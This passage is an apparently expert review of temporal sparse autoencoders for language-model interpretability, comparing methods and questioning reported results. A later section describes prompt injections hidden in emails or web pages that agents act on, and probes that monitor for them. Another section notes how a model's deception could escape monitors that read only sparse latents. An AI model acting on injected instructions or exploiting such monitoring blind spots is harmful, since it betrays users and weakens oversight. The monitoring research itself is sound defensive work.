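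Separate probes of the two parts predicted subject and question more accurately from the high-level latents. In the Matryoshka SAEs, the small inner dictionary accounted for almost all the accuracy on every task. The contrastive loss therefore at least partly separates lasting information from local information, which a nested dictionary alone does not do.

Variations on the method show how much its choices matter. The numbers below are changes in the accuracy of probes on five latents, relative to the normal Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M:

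| Change in training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Use the simpler loss without negative pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the top row, the partner could be up to about 25 tokens back. This made it much easier to identify which question a token came from, but not its subject. So the latents can become better at identifying a text without better representing its subject. The result also suggests that the original gain on subject was not just a side effect of recognizing individual questions.

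### Spliced texts, preference data and steering

The researchers joined unrelated texts, such as a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active Temporal SAE latents mostly switched at the boundaries between texts, while those of the baselines fluctuated from token to token or stayed on across all the texts. Some Temporal SAE latents stayed on after their own text had ended. The researchers suggest that the language model was still representing the earlier context. This is plausible because the encoder's output depends only on the current activation. However, training could also have made these latents sensitive to faint traces of the earlier text that the language model no longer uses.

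As a safety case study, the researchers compared each latent's average activation on rejected and chosen responses, using 1,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. The Temporal SAE latents that were more active on rejected responses included some for crime, violence and social etiquette, and others for legal language, quotations and transition words. The latter group led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, often because people had preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one. With the Matryoshka SAE, the comparison instead turned up latents for topics like bicycle parts. The Temporal SAE's top 15 latents also included "the word the" and "phone numbers", so they did not all represent high-level content.

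Steering means changing a network's output by raising a latent's activation. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B toward 30 concepts, at strengths from 10 to 15,000, and had a language model grade the resulting text for coherence and for the presence of the concept. Temporal SAEs gave the best combinations of the two. Strong steering with the Matryoshka SAE often produced repeated characters, while strong steering with a Temporal SAE latent for medical case reports still produced readable case reports.

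The steering comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. Judging by their index numbers, about three quarters of the Temporal SAE latents listed for this test belong to the high-level part, while about half of the Matryoshka latents belong to the inner dictionary. Some of the Temporal SAE's advantage could therefore come from steering with more general latents. Steering also raises a latent at every token, which is closer to how a persistent latent normally behaves.

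### Slow features and meaningful ones

The method treats slow information as semantic and fast information as syntactic. Examples of the other two combinations are easy to find:

| | Lasts for a long stretch | Passes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Subject of a contract | "Not" in one of its clauses |
| Form | Numbered lines, all capitals | Comma |

The contrastive loss relies on a statistical tendency for meaning to persist across neighboring positions. The probing results suggest that this tendency is real in exam questions and encyclopedia articles. However, the loss cannot distinguish subject matter from numbered lines, which can last for a whole document without affecting what it means. The tendency is also less reliable for brief events. A single "not" can reverse a contract's meaning, and a line of reasoning can change direction at one sentence in which the writer abandons a plan.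 In *Beyond Token Scale*, a Temporal SAE was the best token-level method at matching passages from the same document, but once the usual cue words were gone, it detected under 5% of the places where a chain of reasoning backtracks.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* raises the related objection that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text. A latent that fires at ten isolated tokens out of 100 has no adjacent pair in which it fires at both tokens, and up to 20 pairs in which it fires at only one. If the ten tokens are consecutive, there are nine pairs of the first kind and at most two of the second. The contrastive loss therefore gives the scattered latent no reward, however meaningful its concept.

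How serious this is depends on why the latent is scattered. If the latent turns off at tokens where the activation still represents the concept, a loss that fills the gaps is a sensible correction. The persistence Luo and colleagues measured along latents' directions suggests that this happens at least sometimes. But a network may also store information at particular tokens. The turn-averaging paper cites evidence that the activation at a period summarizes the preceding sentence and that information about a person or place collects at the last token of the name. The tokens in between would then contain little to recover, and a high-level latent could become steadier only by representing something else.

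A scattered concept can still be in the dictionary, because the low-level part has 80% of the latents and no contrastive loss. But it would be in the part that the method associates with syntax, so someone who monitored only the high-level latents for safety could miss it.

### Following features through reasoning training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a Temporal SAE to study how a language model changes as it learns to solve mathematics problems. During training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones. The researchers classed a problem as easy if Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved it in all eight attempts, medium if it solved it in only some, and hard if it never did. The model averaged 30.9% on five benchmarks before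 this training, 38.1% after training on medium problems, 37.6% after training on all problems, 33.6% after training on easy ones and 31.9% after training on hard ones.

The researchers trained a Temporal SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 16 of the model trained on all problems. They froze it and applied it to the other models at successive stages of training, to compare the same latents throughout. A latent received a high "reasoning score" if it activated strongly on many kinds of reasoning words and little elsewhere. They looked for latents whose score rose during training on problems of one difficulty level but not the others, and found five for easy problems, four for medium and 35 for hard.

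They conclude from this that hard problems bring out reasoning features that easier ones do not. The count overstates the evidence, because they give a clear meaning for only five of the 35 latents, including ones for drawing implications and introducing assumptions, and regard the rest as probable statistical artifacts.

When training used one problem at a time, easy problems strengthened latents for equals signs and short statements such as "There are 9 such numbers". Medium problems strengthened latents for operations such as substituting and simplifying. Hard problems strengthened latents for "therefore", "so" and "is", and weakened more of the existing reasoning latents than easy or medium problems did. In some cases, the model had reached the right answer to a hard problem through a shortcut, and training then reinforced that shortcut. In one such case, the average response shrank from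 511 tokens to 46 and accuracy fell on most benchmarks.

They then used the reasoning latents during training to adjust how much each token counted and to supply a substitute reward when all eight solutions were right or all were wrong. The average score rose to 38.4%, from 36.7% for ordinary training on all problems. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, a test of only 30 problems, where the model solved five instead of three. Simply training on medium problems gave 38.1%, only 0.3 points less. The baseline labeled "hard" has exactly the same five scores as the untrained model elsewhere in the paper, so it probably does not show the effect of training on hard problems.

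It is unclear whether temporal training contributed anything here. The only comparison with an ordinary SAE counts latents by the type of token that activates them most strongly. The ordinary SAE had 2,837 latents for reasoning words and the Temporal SAE had 2,875. The Temporal SAE had fewer for digits and punctuation and more for tokens that mark a text's structure. The reasoning score depends on which words activate a latent, not on how long the latent stays active. Testing the value of temporal training would require repeating the analysis with the ordinary SAE to see whether the same differences between easy, medium and hard problems appear.

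## Using earlier positions to explain the current one

Temporal SAEs compare neighboring tokens only during training, but two other designs still use earlier positions after training. In Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues use attention to explain part of each activation from the context, and use a sparse code only for the remainder. In Persistent SAEs, Luo and colleagues give each latent a memory that decays at its own rate.

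### Splitting an activation into a predicted part and a new part

Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs each activation as the sum of two codes that share one dictionary $D$:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z^{p}_t + z^{n}_t).$$

An attention module produces the predicted code $z^p_t$. It first turns every activation into a dense code $v_t = \text{ReLU}(D^\top x_t)$. It then compares the current code with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones according to how well they match:

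$$z^{p}_t = \text{Attention}\big(\text{query } v_t;\ \text{context } v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\big).$$

The new code $z^n_t$ comes from an ordinary sparse encoder, which receives only what the prediction left over:

$$z^{n}_t = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z^{p}_t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK. Training minimizes the error of the combined reconstruction, and only the new code has a sparsity limit.

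The word "predicted" is slightly misleading, because the module uses the current activation to choose which earlier positions to combine, then rescales the result to fit that activation as closely as possible. Suppose the context contains two activations, $(1, 0)$ for French and $(0, 1)$ for legal text, and the current activation is $(0, 3)$. The module can select the second one, multiply it by 3 and "predict" the current activation perfectly. Someone who had seen only the context could not have known which of the two would come next, or how strongly. The predicted part is therefore whatever the module can construct from the context, including parts that could not have been forecast from it.

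The design keeps part of the independence assumption. The sparsity limit on $z^n_t$ is the same at every position, so by the argument that applies to ordinary SAEs, the new codes are assumed to be independent draws from one distribution. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Several tokens in a row can contain information that the earlier text could not supply, for example when a contract suddenly turns into a recipe.

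Lubana and colleagues call the method a "Temporal SAE" in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, but it has no contrastive loss and is unrelated to the other method of that name.

### Most of the length, little of the variance

Lubana and colleagues trained the method and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the results were:

| | Normalized error | Variance explained |
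|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| TopK SAE | 0.144 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.139 | 0.79 |
| Attention module trained alone | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139 | 0.79 |
| – its predicted part only | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| – its new part only | 4.28 | 0.66 |

The full method reconstructs about as well as a BatchTopK SAE on web text, simple stories and code. The predicted part accounts for 80% of the reconstruction's norm on web text and about 75% on stories and code, but by itself it explains only 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues point out that the 80% figure agrees with the 80% of variance that a 500-token context could explain, but norm and variance are different quantities.

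A vector that is the same at every position can be long and still explain no variance. Suppose the activations at three positions are the numbers 8, 10 and 12, the predicted part is always 10, and the new part is −2, 0 and 2. The predicted part then makes up nearly all of the length but explains none of the variance. The new part explains all of the variance, but reconstructing the activations from it alone leaves an error of 10 at every position.

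Something like this seems to happen in Gemma. In most rows of the table, the normalized error is about 0.6 times the unexplained variance (for the ReLU SAE, $0.6 \times 0.31 \approx 0.19$). At that rate, the 34% of variance that the new part leaves unexplained would produce an error of about 0.2, but the actual error is 4.28. Almost all of the difference must come from an error that is nearly constant across positions, because constant errors don't affect variance explained. A large share of the predicted part is therefore probably a fixed offset, which an ordinary SAE can store in its decoder bias without using the context.

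The rest of the predicted part is real contextual content, but it is hard to interpret. For each text, the predicted code uses about 2,000 latents and the new code about 8,000. Lubana and colleagues reply that the number of nonzero latents is the wrong measure. Over one text, the predicted codes have an effective rank of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the new codes, so the predicted codes are mostly mixtures of 20 to 30 patterns. The predicted part is simple in that sense, but each pattern can involve many latents, and the patterns may differ between texts, so nobody can label them once and reuse the labels as with ordinary latents.

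The data alone also don't determine what goes into each part. An activation can often be divided in several ways that reconstruct it equally well, and the predicted code has no penalty of its own. Lubana and colleagues found that the two parts competed during training. At first the new part did most of the reconstruction, because an ordinary sparse encoder learns faster than the attention module. After an unstable period, the predicted part usually took over. In some runs, the new part later took over again and made the prediction useless. This reversal was rare with Gemma but common with Llama-3.1-8B until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a deep layer of Llama, the predicted part never did most of the reconstruction. They suggest that a network's last layers discard context because they serve mainly to predict the next token, but training instability could also explain the result. They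 propose a loss with separate terms for the two parts, which would stop the competition.

### Stories, events and slow signals

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predicted part captures slowly changing information. They used a Fourier transform to split the activations of a story into a slow part and a fast part, each with about half of the signal's energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the similarities between positions in each code matched those in each part. The predicted code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.35 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, so ordinary codes contain both kinds of information but reflect the fast kind more strongly.

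This separation comes partly from the module's design. If the module weighted all earlier tokens equally, then at the hundredth token its average would move only about 1% of the way toward the latest activation, whatever the text was about. But attention can shift its weights abruptly, so slow change is not guaranteed. When Lubana and colleagues trained the attention module without the sparse encoder, its codes also grouped tokens by event but followed a much more winding path through the story, so joint training contributes something beyond the averaging.

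Tortuosity measures how much the codes wind when drawn as a path in three dimensions, and it is higher when the path keeps changing direction. In one short story, the raw activations had a tortuosity of 76.9 and the predicted code 2.8. Ordinary SAE codes wound at least as much as the activations and tended to group tokens by word, so all occurrences of "and" were close together. In conversations between a user and a chatbot, the predicted codes separated the two speakers and moved smoothly through each turn, even though the training data came from the version of the model without chat training.

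One experiment tested whether the slow signal follows the plot of a story. It used 50 stories with abrupt changes of event, written by GPT-5, which also marked where each event began. In one, two girls look at the stars and then start writing a Python program. The predicted codes were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. The new codes and the codes from ordinary SAEs showed little similarity between tokens in either case.

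Distance between tokens could also explain this result. Two tokens in the same event are usually closer together than two tokens in different events, so any slowly changing code would be more similar within events. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens that are equally far apart, with and without an event boundary between them. If similarity is sharply lower for the pairs that cross a boundary, the code changes with events and not only with distance.

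Adding random noise to the activations raises a similar problem. The full method lost explained variance more gradually than the ordinary SAEs, which eventually explained almost none. But averaging over 100 equally weighted tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor of ten, whether or not the average contains anything meaningful.

### Garden path sentences and a grid of words

In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" as a noun and then have to reread it as a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of these garden path sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, the verb and the object, and measured the cosine similarity between them:

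| Code | Garden path: verb–subject | Garden path: verb–object | Control: verb–subject | Control: verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| TopK SAE | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| New part | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Predicted part | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

They argue that the model cannot know the right reading until it reaches the object, so it must keep both readings open. They therefore expect the verb to be about as similar to the subject in both kinds of sentence, and only the predicted part behaves this way. In individual examples, clustering the predicted codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering ordinary SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one.

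The averages are weak evidence that the predicted part parses the sentences. A code that mostly ignored individual words would also look the same in both kinds of sentence. If grouping the verb with its object indicates a correct parse, every code in the table meets that test, and the ordinary SAEs separate the subject from the verb more clearly than the predicted part does. The predicted code at "boat" can also directly include earlier codes, such as the one at "man", which makes the codes at those two words more similar regardless of the grammar.

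The last test used structure that exists only in the context. The researchers placed nine random words on a three-by-three grid and wrote out a long random walk between neighboring words. After enough steps, Gemma's predictions followed the grid, and a two-dimensional projection of its activations showed the grid's layout. The layout was also clear in the same projection of the predicted codes, but only partly visible in those of the new codes and ordinary SAE codes.

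They then moved the last position's code to another word's place in this projection, to see whether Gemma would predict that word's neighbors. When they used the predicted part, it did so for four of the nine words. According to the main text, this worked with no other code, but the appendix reports that two of the four also responded to changes in the new part. The grid was already visible in the raw activations, so the predicted part preserved an existing pattern, which the sparse codes partly broke up.

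### A fading memory for each latent

A Persistent SAE starts with an ordinary BatchTopK encoder, which gives latent $j$ an input $a_j(t)$ at each token. The latent's state is a running average of its inputs:

$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t) + \lambda_j\,h_j(t-1).$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the inputs, as $\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(t) + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each latent has its own persistence $\lambda_j$, which training adjusts between 0 and 0.999. At $\lambda_j = 0$, the latent has no memory and works as in an ordinary SAE. All states start at zero for each text.

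The table shows how two latents respond to the same inputs:

| Input | State with $\lambda = 0.5$ | State with $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 once, then 0 | 5 at that token, 0.01 nine tokens later | 0.10 at that token, 0.09 nine tokens later |
| 10 at every token | 5 at the first token, 9.99 at the tenth | 0.10 at the first, 0.96 at the tenth, 6.3 at the hundredth |
| 10 and 0 in turn | Settles into 6.7 and 3.3 in turn | Settles into 5.03 and 4.97 in turn |

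Without new input, the state halves after one token at $\lambda = 0.5$, after 69 tokens at 0.99 and after 693 at the maximum of 0.999. The bottom row shows that a slow latent removes flicker almost completely but responds late. A latent with $\lambda = 0.99$ would need an input of 300 to contribute 3 to the reconstruction at the token where its feature first appears.

Memory also lets a latent represent a lasting feature using less of the budget $K$, because only the inputs count toward $K$, not the state carried forward. For example, a latent with $\lambda = 0.99$ that receives an input of 100 at every tenth token keeps a state between about 9.6 and 10.5. It contributes at every token but uses a tenth of the budget that an ordinary latent would need to do the same.

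The encoder still does not use the state from previous tokens. If the evidence for a feature is weak at some token, a high state does not make the encoder more likely to activate the latent, and the memory compensates for the missing activation after the encoder has run.

### What the learned timescales measure

Luo and colleagues based the design on their experiments with real and spliced documents. They used earlier codes, with a fitted weight for each latent, to help reconstruct the current activation, and found that the improvement shrank with distance. Codes from 32 tokens earlier still removed 0.1% to 0.2% of the error in Pythia-160M, but the improvement had almost vanished after 16 tokens in Gemma 2 2B.

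The fitted weights were positive for 76% to 91% of the latents, so an active latent usually predicted that the SAE would underestimate the same direction at the next token, as one would expect if latents sometimes turn off while their features are still present. Letting each latent also contribute along the directions most similar to its own helped more than using the directions of latents that tend to be active nearby. This supports making each latent depend only on its own earlier activations.

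In trained Persistent SAEs, the influence of earlier positions faded quickly for most latents. In Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ was about 0.14, and 95% of latents were below about 0.46. Training from very different initial values of $\lambda$ gave nearly the same distribution. So did training on texts of different lengths, with the median rising only from 0.12 at 32 tokens to 0.15 at 512.

Even the latents that the paper calls slow, the top 1% by $\lambda$, have short memories compared with a document. The slowest example it lists, a Gemma latent for cosmology with $\lambda = 0.918$, loses half of its state in about eight tokens and keeps 1.4% after 50. (Three of the five "slow" examples from Pythia have a $\lambda$ below 0.4, less than the 95th percentile in the paper's other results, so they may not belong in the top 1%.)

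A latent with a short memory (a low $\lambda$) can still represent a lasting feature. The language model itself carries information forward, so the encoder can find the feature again in each new activation, and the latent needs a long memory only if remembering improves the reconstruction further. The short memories found here are therefore consistent with the measurements on ordinary SAEs, where the signal along a typical latent's direction was still above average after 512 tokens. Latents with a higher $\lambda$ also had longer-lasting signals along their directions.

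Larger models had slower latents. The median $\lambda$ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and the trend held across ten models from three families. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer dependencies. Another possible explanation is that every SAE had 16,384 latents and a budget of 20, which is probably tighter for a larger model's activations. Memory adds active latents without using the budget, so a tighter budget makes memory more useful during training.

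### Finding the subject of a text

To see what the slow latents represent, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions on different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. They gave the probe a growing share of the latents, starting with the slowest. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a token from the right subject above a token from another, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, including simpler methods that add a running average to a trained BatchTopK SAE:

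| Code given to the probe | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of latents | With 10% | With all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random order | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$, random order | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK averaged with learned $\lambda_j$, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
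| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE's latents, about 164, identify the subject almost as well as the full dictionary, and nearly as well as latents the researchers chose using subject labels. This is useful because nobody has to know in advance which subjects to look for. The result depends on training the encoder and the memories together. When the researchers added learned memories to an SAE that was already trained, the slowest latents were hardly better than chance at identifying the subject.

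With all the latents available, however, an ordinary SAE averaged over time with $\lambda = 0.9$ identifies subjects better than the Persistent SAE, scoring 0.91 against 0.83. This average reconstructs activations badly, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a passage is about. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of putting the subject into a few latents, identifiable by their $\lambda$, while still reconstructing individual tokens well.

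Most of the difference between subjects in the slow latents' states comes from accumulating inputs over positions. In one text joined from four subjects, the states had an average similarity 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects, while for the inputs to the same latents the difference was 0.03. The inputs also score as less smooth than the codes of ordinary SAEs, and only the averaging makes the states smooth. Slow latents receive input unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast latents receive it more often at nouns. This fits the idea that slow latents update at a few positions where the language model gathers information about the preceding text.

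A slow latent does not necessarily represent a subject on its own. Luo and colleagues found groups of latents that tend to be active near each other, including groups for sports, clinical studies and family. When one document was followed by another on the same subject, the other latents in a latent's group were more active than when the subject changed. This difference was larger than the one for the latent itself, and lasted for up to 256 tokens. So part of the information about a subject is spread across many latents, and giving each latent a memory does not combine that information into a single latent.

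The slow latents are also harder to describe. Written descriptions predicted the inputs of fast latents with a score of 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for slow latents. The gap may be partly due to the test, which only checks predictions of where a latent receives input, not what its state represents.

### Monitoring for prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues used recorded runs of a Llama-3.3-70B agent handling simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They kept only failed attacks, so that a monitor could not succeed just by detecting a suspicious bank transfer. Gemma 2 2B then processed each recording as an outside monitor.

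A probe was trained to detect injections at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied without retraining up to 350 tokens later. At the last token, it was most accurate with the fast latents and the ordinary SAEs. Its accuracy with both fell toward chance as the distance grew, while the slow latents kept more of the signal.

The memory alone can hardly explain this. A latent with $\lambda = 0.918$ would retain about one part in ten trillion after 350 tokens, and even one with $\lambda = 0.99$ would retain only 3%. Unless the useful latents decay much more slowly than those the paper lists, they must keep receiving new input from the monitor's activations, which still reflect the injection. Luo and colleagues think both memory and new input contribute. Separating them would require applying the probe to the inputs and to the carried states at each distance.

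The comparison also omits a simple alternative, in which a monitor could apply an ordinary SAE's probe at every token and keep the highest score so far. That score would not fade, but false alarms would persist too. The methods that lost the signal in this study had no memory, so the study does not show that learned timescales are better than other ways of retaining the signal.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the monitor whether the run contained an injection. For each probe, they built a direction from the 128 latents that mattered most to it, then added it to or subtracted it from the activation at the end of the question. The slow latents' direction shifted the answer toward "yes" most strongly and consistently, while directions from ordinary SAEs had little effect or the opposite effect. This shows that the monitor's answer depends on what these directions represent. It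 does not test the memory, because the researchers changed a single activation directly. It also does not show that anything similar influenced the agent, which was a different model.

### Counting active latents when the code has a memory

The usual measure of sparsity, $L_0$, is ambiguous when latents keep state from earlier tokens. In Pythia-160M, a Persistent SAE activates about 22 latents per token, close to its budget of 20, but its decoder uses all of the latents with nonzero state, about 476. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a latent last active 20 tokens ago still counts among the 476, although its state has fallen to about a millionth of its original value.

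The right count depends on the purpose. Someone who follows a text from the beginning needs only the 22 new inputs at each token, because earlier inputs determine the rest of the state. Someone who starts in the middle has to look at the whole state to know what the decoder is using. The larger count is not very informative for an ordinary SAE, and the smaller one leaves out hundreds of contributions that a Persistent SAE benefits from.

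Luo and colleagues therefore also measured reconstruction when the decoder could use only the largest entries at each token. They included a version of Temporal Feature Analysis that they had trained themselves:

| Model and method | Entries the decoder uses | Variance explained, all entries | Largest 40 | Largest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 19 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
| Pythia, Persistent | 476 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
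| Pythia, Temporal Feature Analysis | 2,661 | 0.913 | 0.309 | 0.238 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 20 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Gemma, Persistent | 560 | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Gemma, Temporal Feature Analysis | 3,678 | 0.623 | 0.319 | 0.294 |

Most of a Persistent SAE's state matters little for reconstruction, since 40 entries work nearly as well as all of them. With 20 entries, it reconstructs somewhat worse than a BatchTopK SAE, especially on Gemma, so memory gives no advantage in reconstruction when both use the same number of entries.

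The test is less fair to Temporal Feature Analysis. Its predicted code can be low-dimensional without being concentrated in a few large entries, just as a diagonal line has one dimension but its points have two nonzero coordinates. Keeping only the 20 largest of several thousand entries destroys such a code. The drop to 0.24 shows that the largest latents are not enough to read the code, but it doesn't show that the code contains thousands of separate pieces of information.

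The smaller count is also harder to justify for Temporal Feature Analysis than for a Persistent SAE. A Persistent SAE's carried state depends only on the past, whereas in Temporal Feature Analysis the current activation determines how much each earlier position contributes to the predicted code. Some information about the current token therefore enters through this dense code without counting toward the sparsity limit.

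### A billion parameters against sixteen thousand

The two methods differ most in how many parameters they use to process earlier positions. With 16,384 latents, a Persistent SAE adds 16,384 parameters, one $\lambda$ per latent. For codes of the same size, the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about 1.07 billion, in four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. That is more than six times the size of Pythia-160M, one of the language models it helps to interpret.

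Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and Persistent SAEs on about 500 million tokens. Despite its extra parameters, Temporal Feature Analysis explained less of the variance, at 91% in Pythia and 62% in Gemma, compared with 93% and 73% for Persistent SAEs. Descriptions of Temporal Feature Analysis's new latents were also less accurate, with scores of 0.74 and 0.78.

The Gemma result is hard to reconcile with the 79% that Lubana and colleagues reported for the same model, where the method did as well as a BatchTopK SAE. They trained on twice as many activations with a higher learning rate, and such a large module probably needs more data than an ordinary SAE. The comparison also comes from the developers of the competing method, the Persistent SAE. It shows that a Persistent SAE needs much less training to perform well, but not how the two methods would compare if both were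 trained enough.

The large module can use attention to retrieve information directly from distant positions, such as an earlier mention of a character's name that returns after 300 tokens. By then, a latent with $\lambda = 0.918$ retains almost nothing of the earlier mention and would have to detect the name again.

Using earlier positions to predict the current activation can hide the computation a researcher wants to study. Suppose a language model continues "The keys belong to" with "Alice", a name from the start of the story. Its attention layers have copied the name into the current activation. The attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis can also find "Alice" in an earlier code and assign the name to the predicted part, so the sparse part doesn't have to include it. The reconstruction is accurate, but the retrieval that explains the model's answer is now captured only in the attention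 module, a second network that nobody has interpreted.

Safety monitoring would face the same problem with lasting states. If a model begins to deceive a user early in a conversation and its activations continue to show it, a latent for deception might appear in the sparse code only at the beginning, because the later signal would be predictable from context. Someone who read only the sparse latents, which are the ones with labels, would miss that the deception continued.

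A context module powerful enough to reproduce the language model's computation would leave nothing for the sparse part to explain. The attention module is far from that point, since it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance when trained alone. Lubana and colleagues also found that a narrower module reconstructed about as well, so much of the original module's size may be unnecessary. A researcher could also inspect the module's attention weights to check whether it had attended to "Alice".

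A Persistent SAE can do little hidden computation, because each latent carries forward only a fainter copy of its own earlier value. However, its state can retain content that is no longer present in the language model. In Gemma, between 65% and 70% of the state's total size at a typical token came from earlier tokens. When the subject changes, the old latents fade at a fixed rate, even if the language model stopped representing the old subject immediately. A state that remains high is therefore evidence that the feature was present recently, but confirming that it is still present requires checking the current activation.

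## Convolutional dictionaries and dictionaries over windows

A Persistent SAE carries a latent forward in time, but the latent always contributes along the same direction, so a single latent can't represent a fixed phrase that has a different activation at each token. A latent with a separate direction for each of several consecutive positions could represent the phrase. Dictionaries of such latents are common in signal processing, and researchers have recently trained related ones on language models and image generators.

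### Filters that can start anywhere

Convolutional sparse coding describes a signal as a sum of short patterns called filters. Each filter has an activation map, which contains one number for every position where the filter could start. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. Where one isn't, the reconstruction includes a copy of the filter that starts there, multiplied by the number. If filter $j$ consists of $g_j(0), \dots, g_j(L-1)$ and its map is $z_j$, the reconstruction at position $t$ is

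$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_j \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} g_j(k)\, z_j(t-k).$$

The inner sum is the convolution of the filter with its map. In a dictionary for activations, each $g_j(k)$ would be a vector with the same dimension as an activation, so a filter would be a sequence of $L$ directions. With $L = 1$, the formula is the decoder of a position-wise SAE without its bias. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the maps, and limits each filter's overall norm to one.

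The method grew out of work on sound and images. *Shift-Invariant Sparse Coding for Audio Classification* (Grosse, Raina and colleagues, 2012) considers half a second of speech, which at 16,000 samples per second is a vector of 8,000 numbers. Ordinary sparse coding has to learn the same sound separately at each time offset. A single convolutional filter lasting a tenth of a second has 1,600 numbers and can start at any of 6,401 positions in the vector.

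Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, trace convolutional sparse coding to a problem that Simoncelli and colleagues noticed in 1992. When they slightly shifted a signal that a wavelet code represented with a single coefficient, the code became completely dense. Dictionaries trained on image patches had a related problem, since many of their patterns were shifted copies of one another. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes how Zeiler and colleagues later stacked convolutional codes in layers, using each layer's maps as input to the next.

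If a signal shifts by three positions, shifting the maps in its convolutional code by three positions reconstructs it equally well and at the same penalty, except near the edges. For a language model, this is true when the array of activations shifts, but only roughly true when the text does. Adding three words to the start of a document shifts the later tokens and also changes their activations, because those tokens can attend to the new words.

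### One filter in place of three latents

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that a three-token pattern occurs twice in eight tokens, at different strengths:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2A | 2B | 2C | 0 | A | B | C |
| Latent for A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent for B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
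| Latent for C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Map of the filter (A, B, C) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A position-wise SAE needs three latents and six nonzero values, while the filter needs one map and two nonzero values. After the filter in the table is rescaled from length $\sqrt{3}$ to length one, the values in its map add up to about 5.2, compared with 9 for the three latents, so the L1 penalty is also lower for the filter.

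The same effect would help with weak, lasting features. In the earlier example, a feature had strength 0.5 at each of 36 positions, and representing it did not lower the loss of a position-wise SAE with $\lambda = 1$. A filter that covers all 36 positions combines the signal into a single value of 3, and using it lowers the loss by 6.25, the same reduction as for a feature of strength 3 at one position.

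This works only if the feature lasts about as long as the filter. If the feature lasts 18 tokens, a copy of the 36-position filter also adds the feature's direction at 18 tokens where the feature is absent. Topics and languages vary in how long they last, so convolution seems better suited to phrases and other patterns of fixed length.

### Overlapping copies

The filter $(A, B, C)$ is easy to find because it doesn't resemble a shifted copy of itself. Shifting it by one position lines up $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, and both pairs are perpendicular. A filter for a lasting feature has the same direction $c$ at every position, so copies that start one position apart are nearly the same. Grosse and colleagues point out that this similarity makes it hard to tell which of two neighboring starting points explains the signal better.

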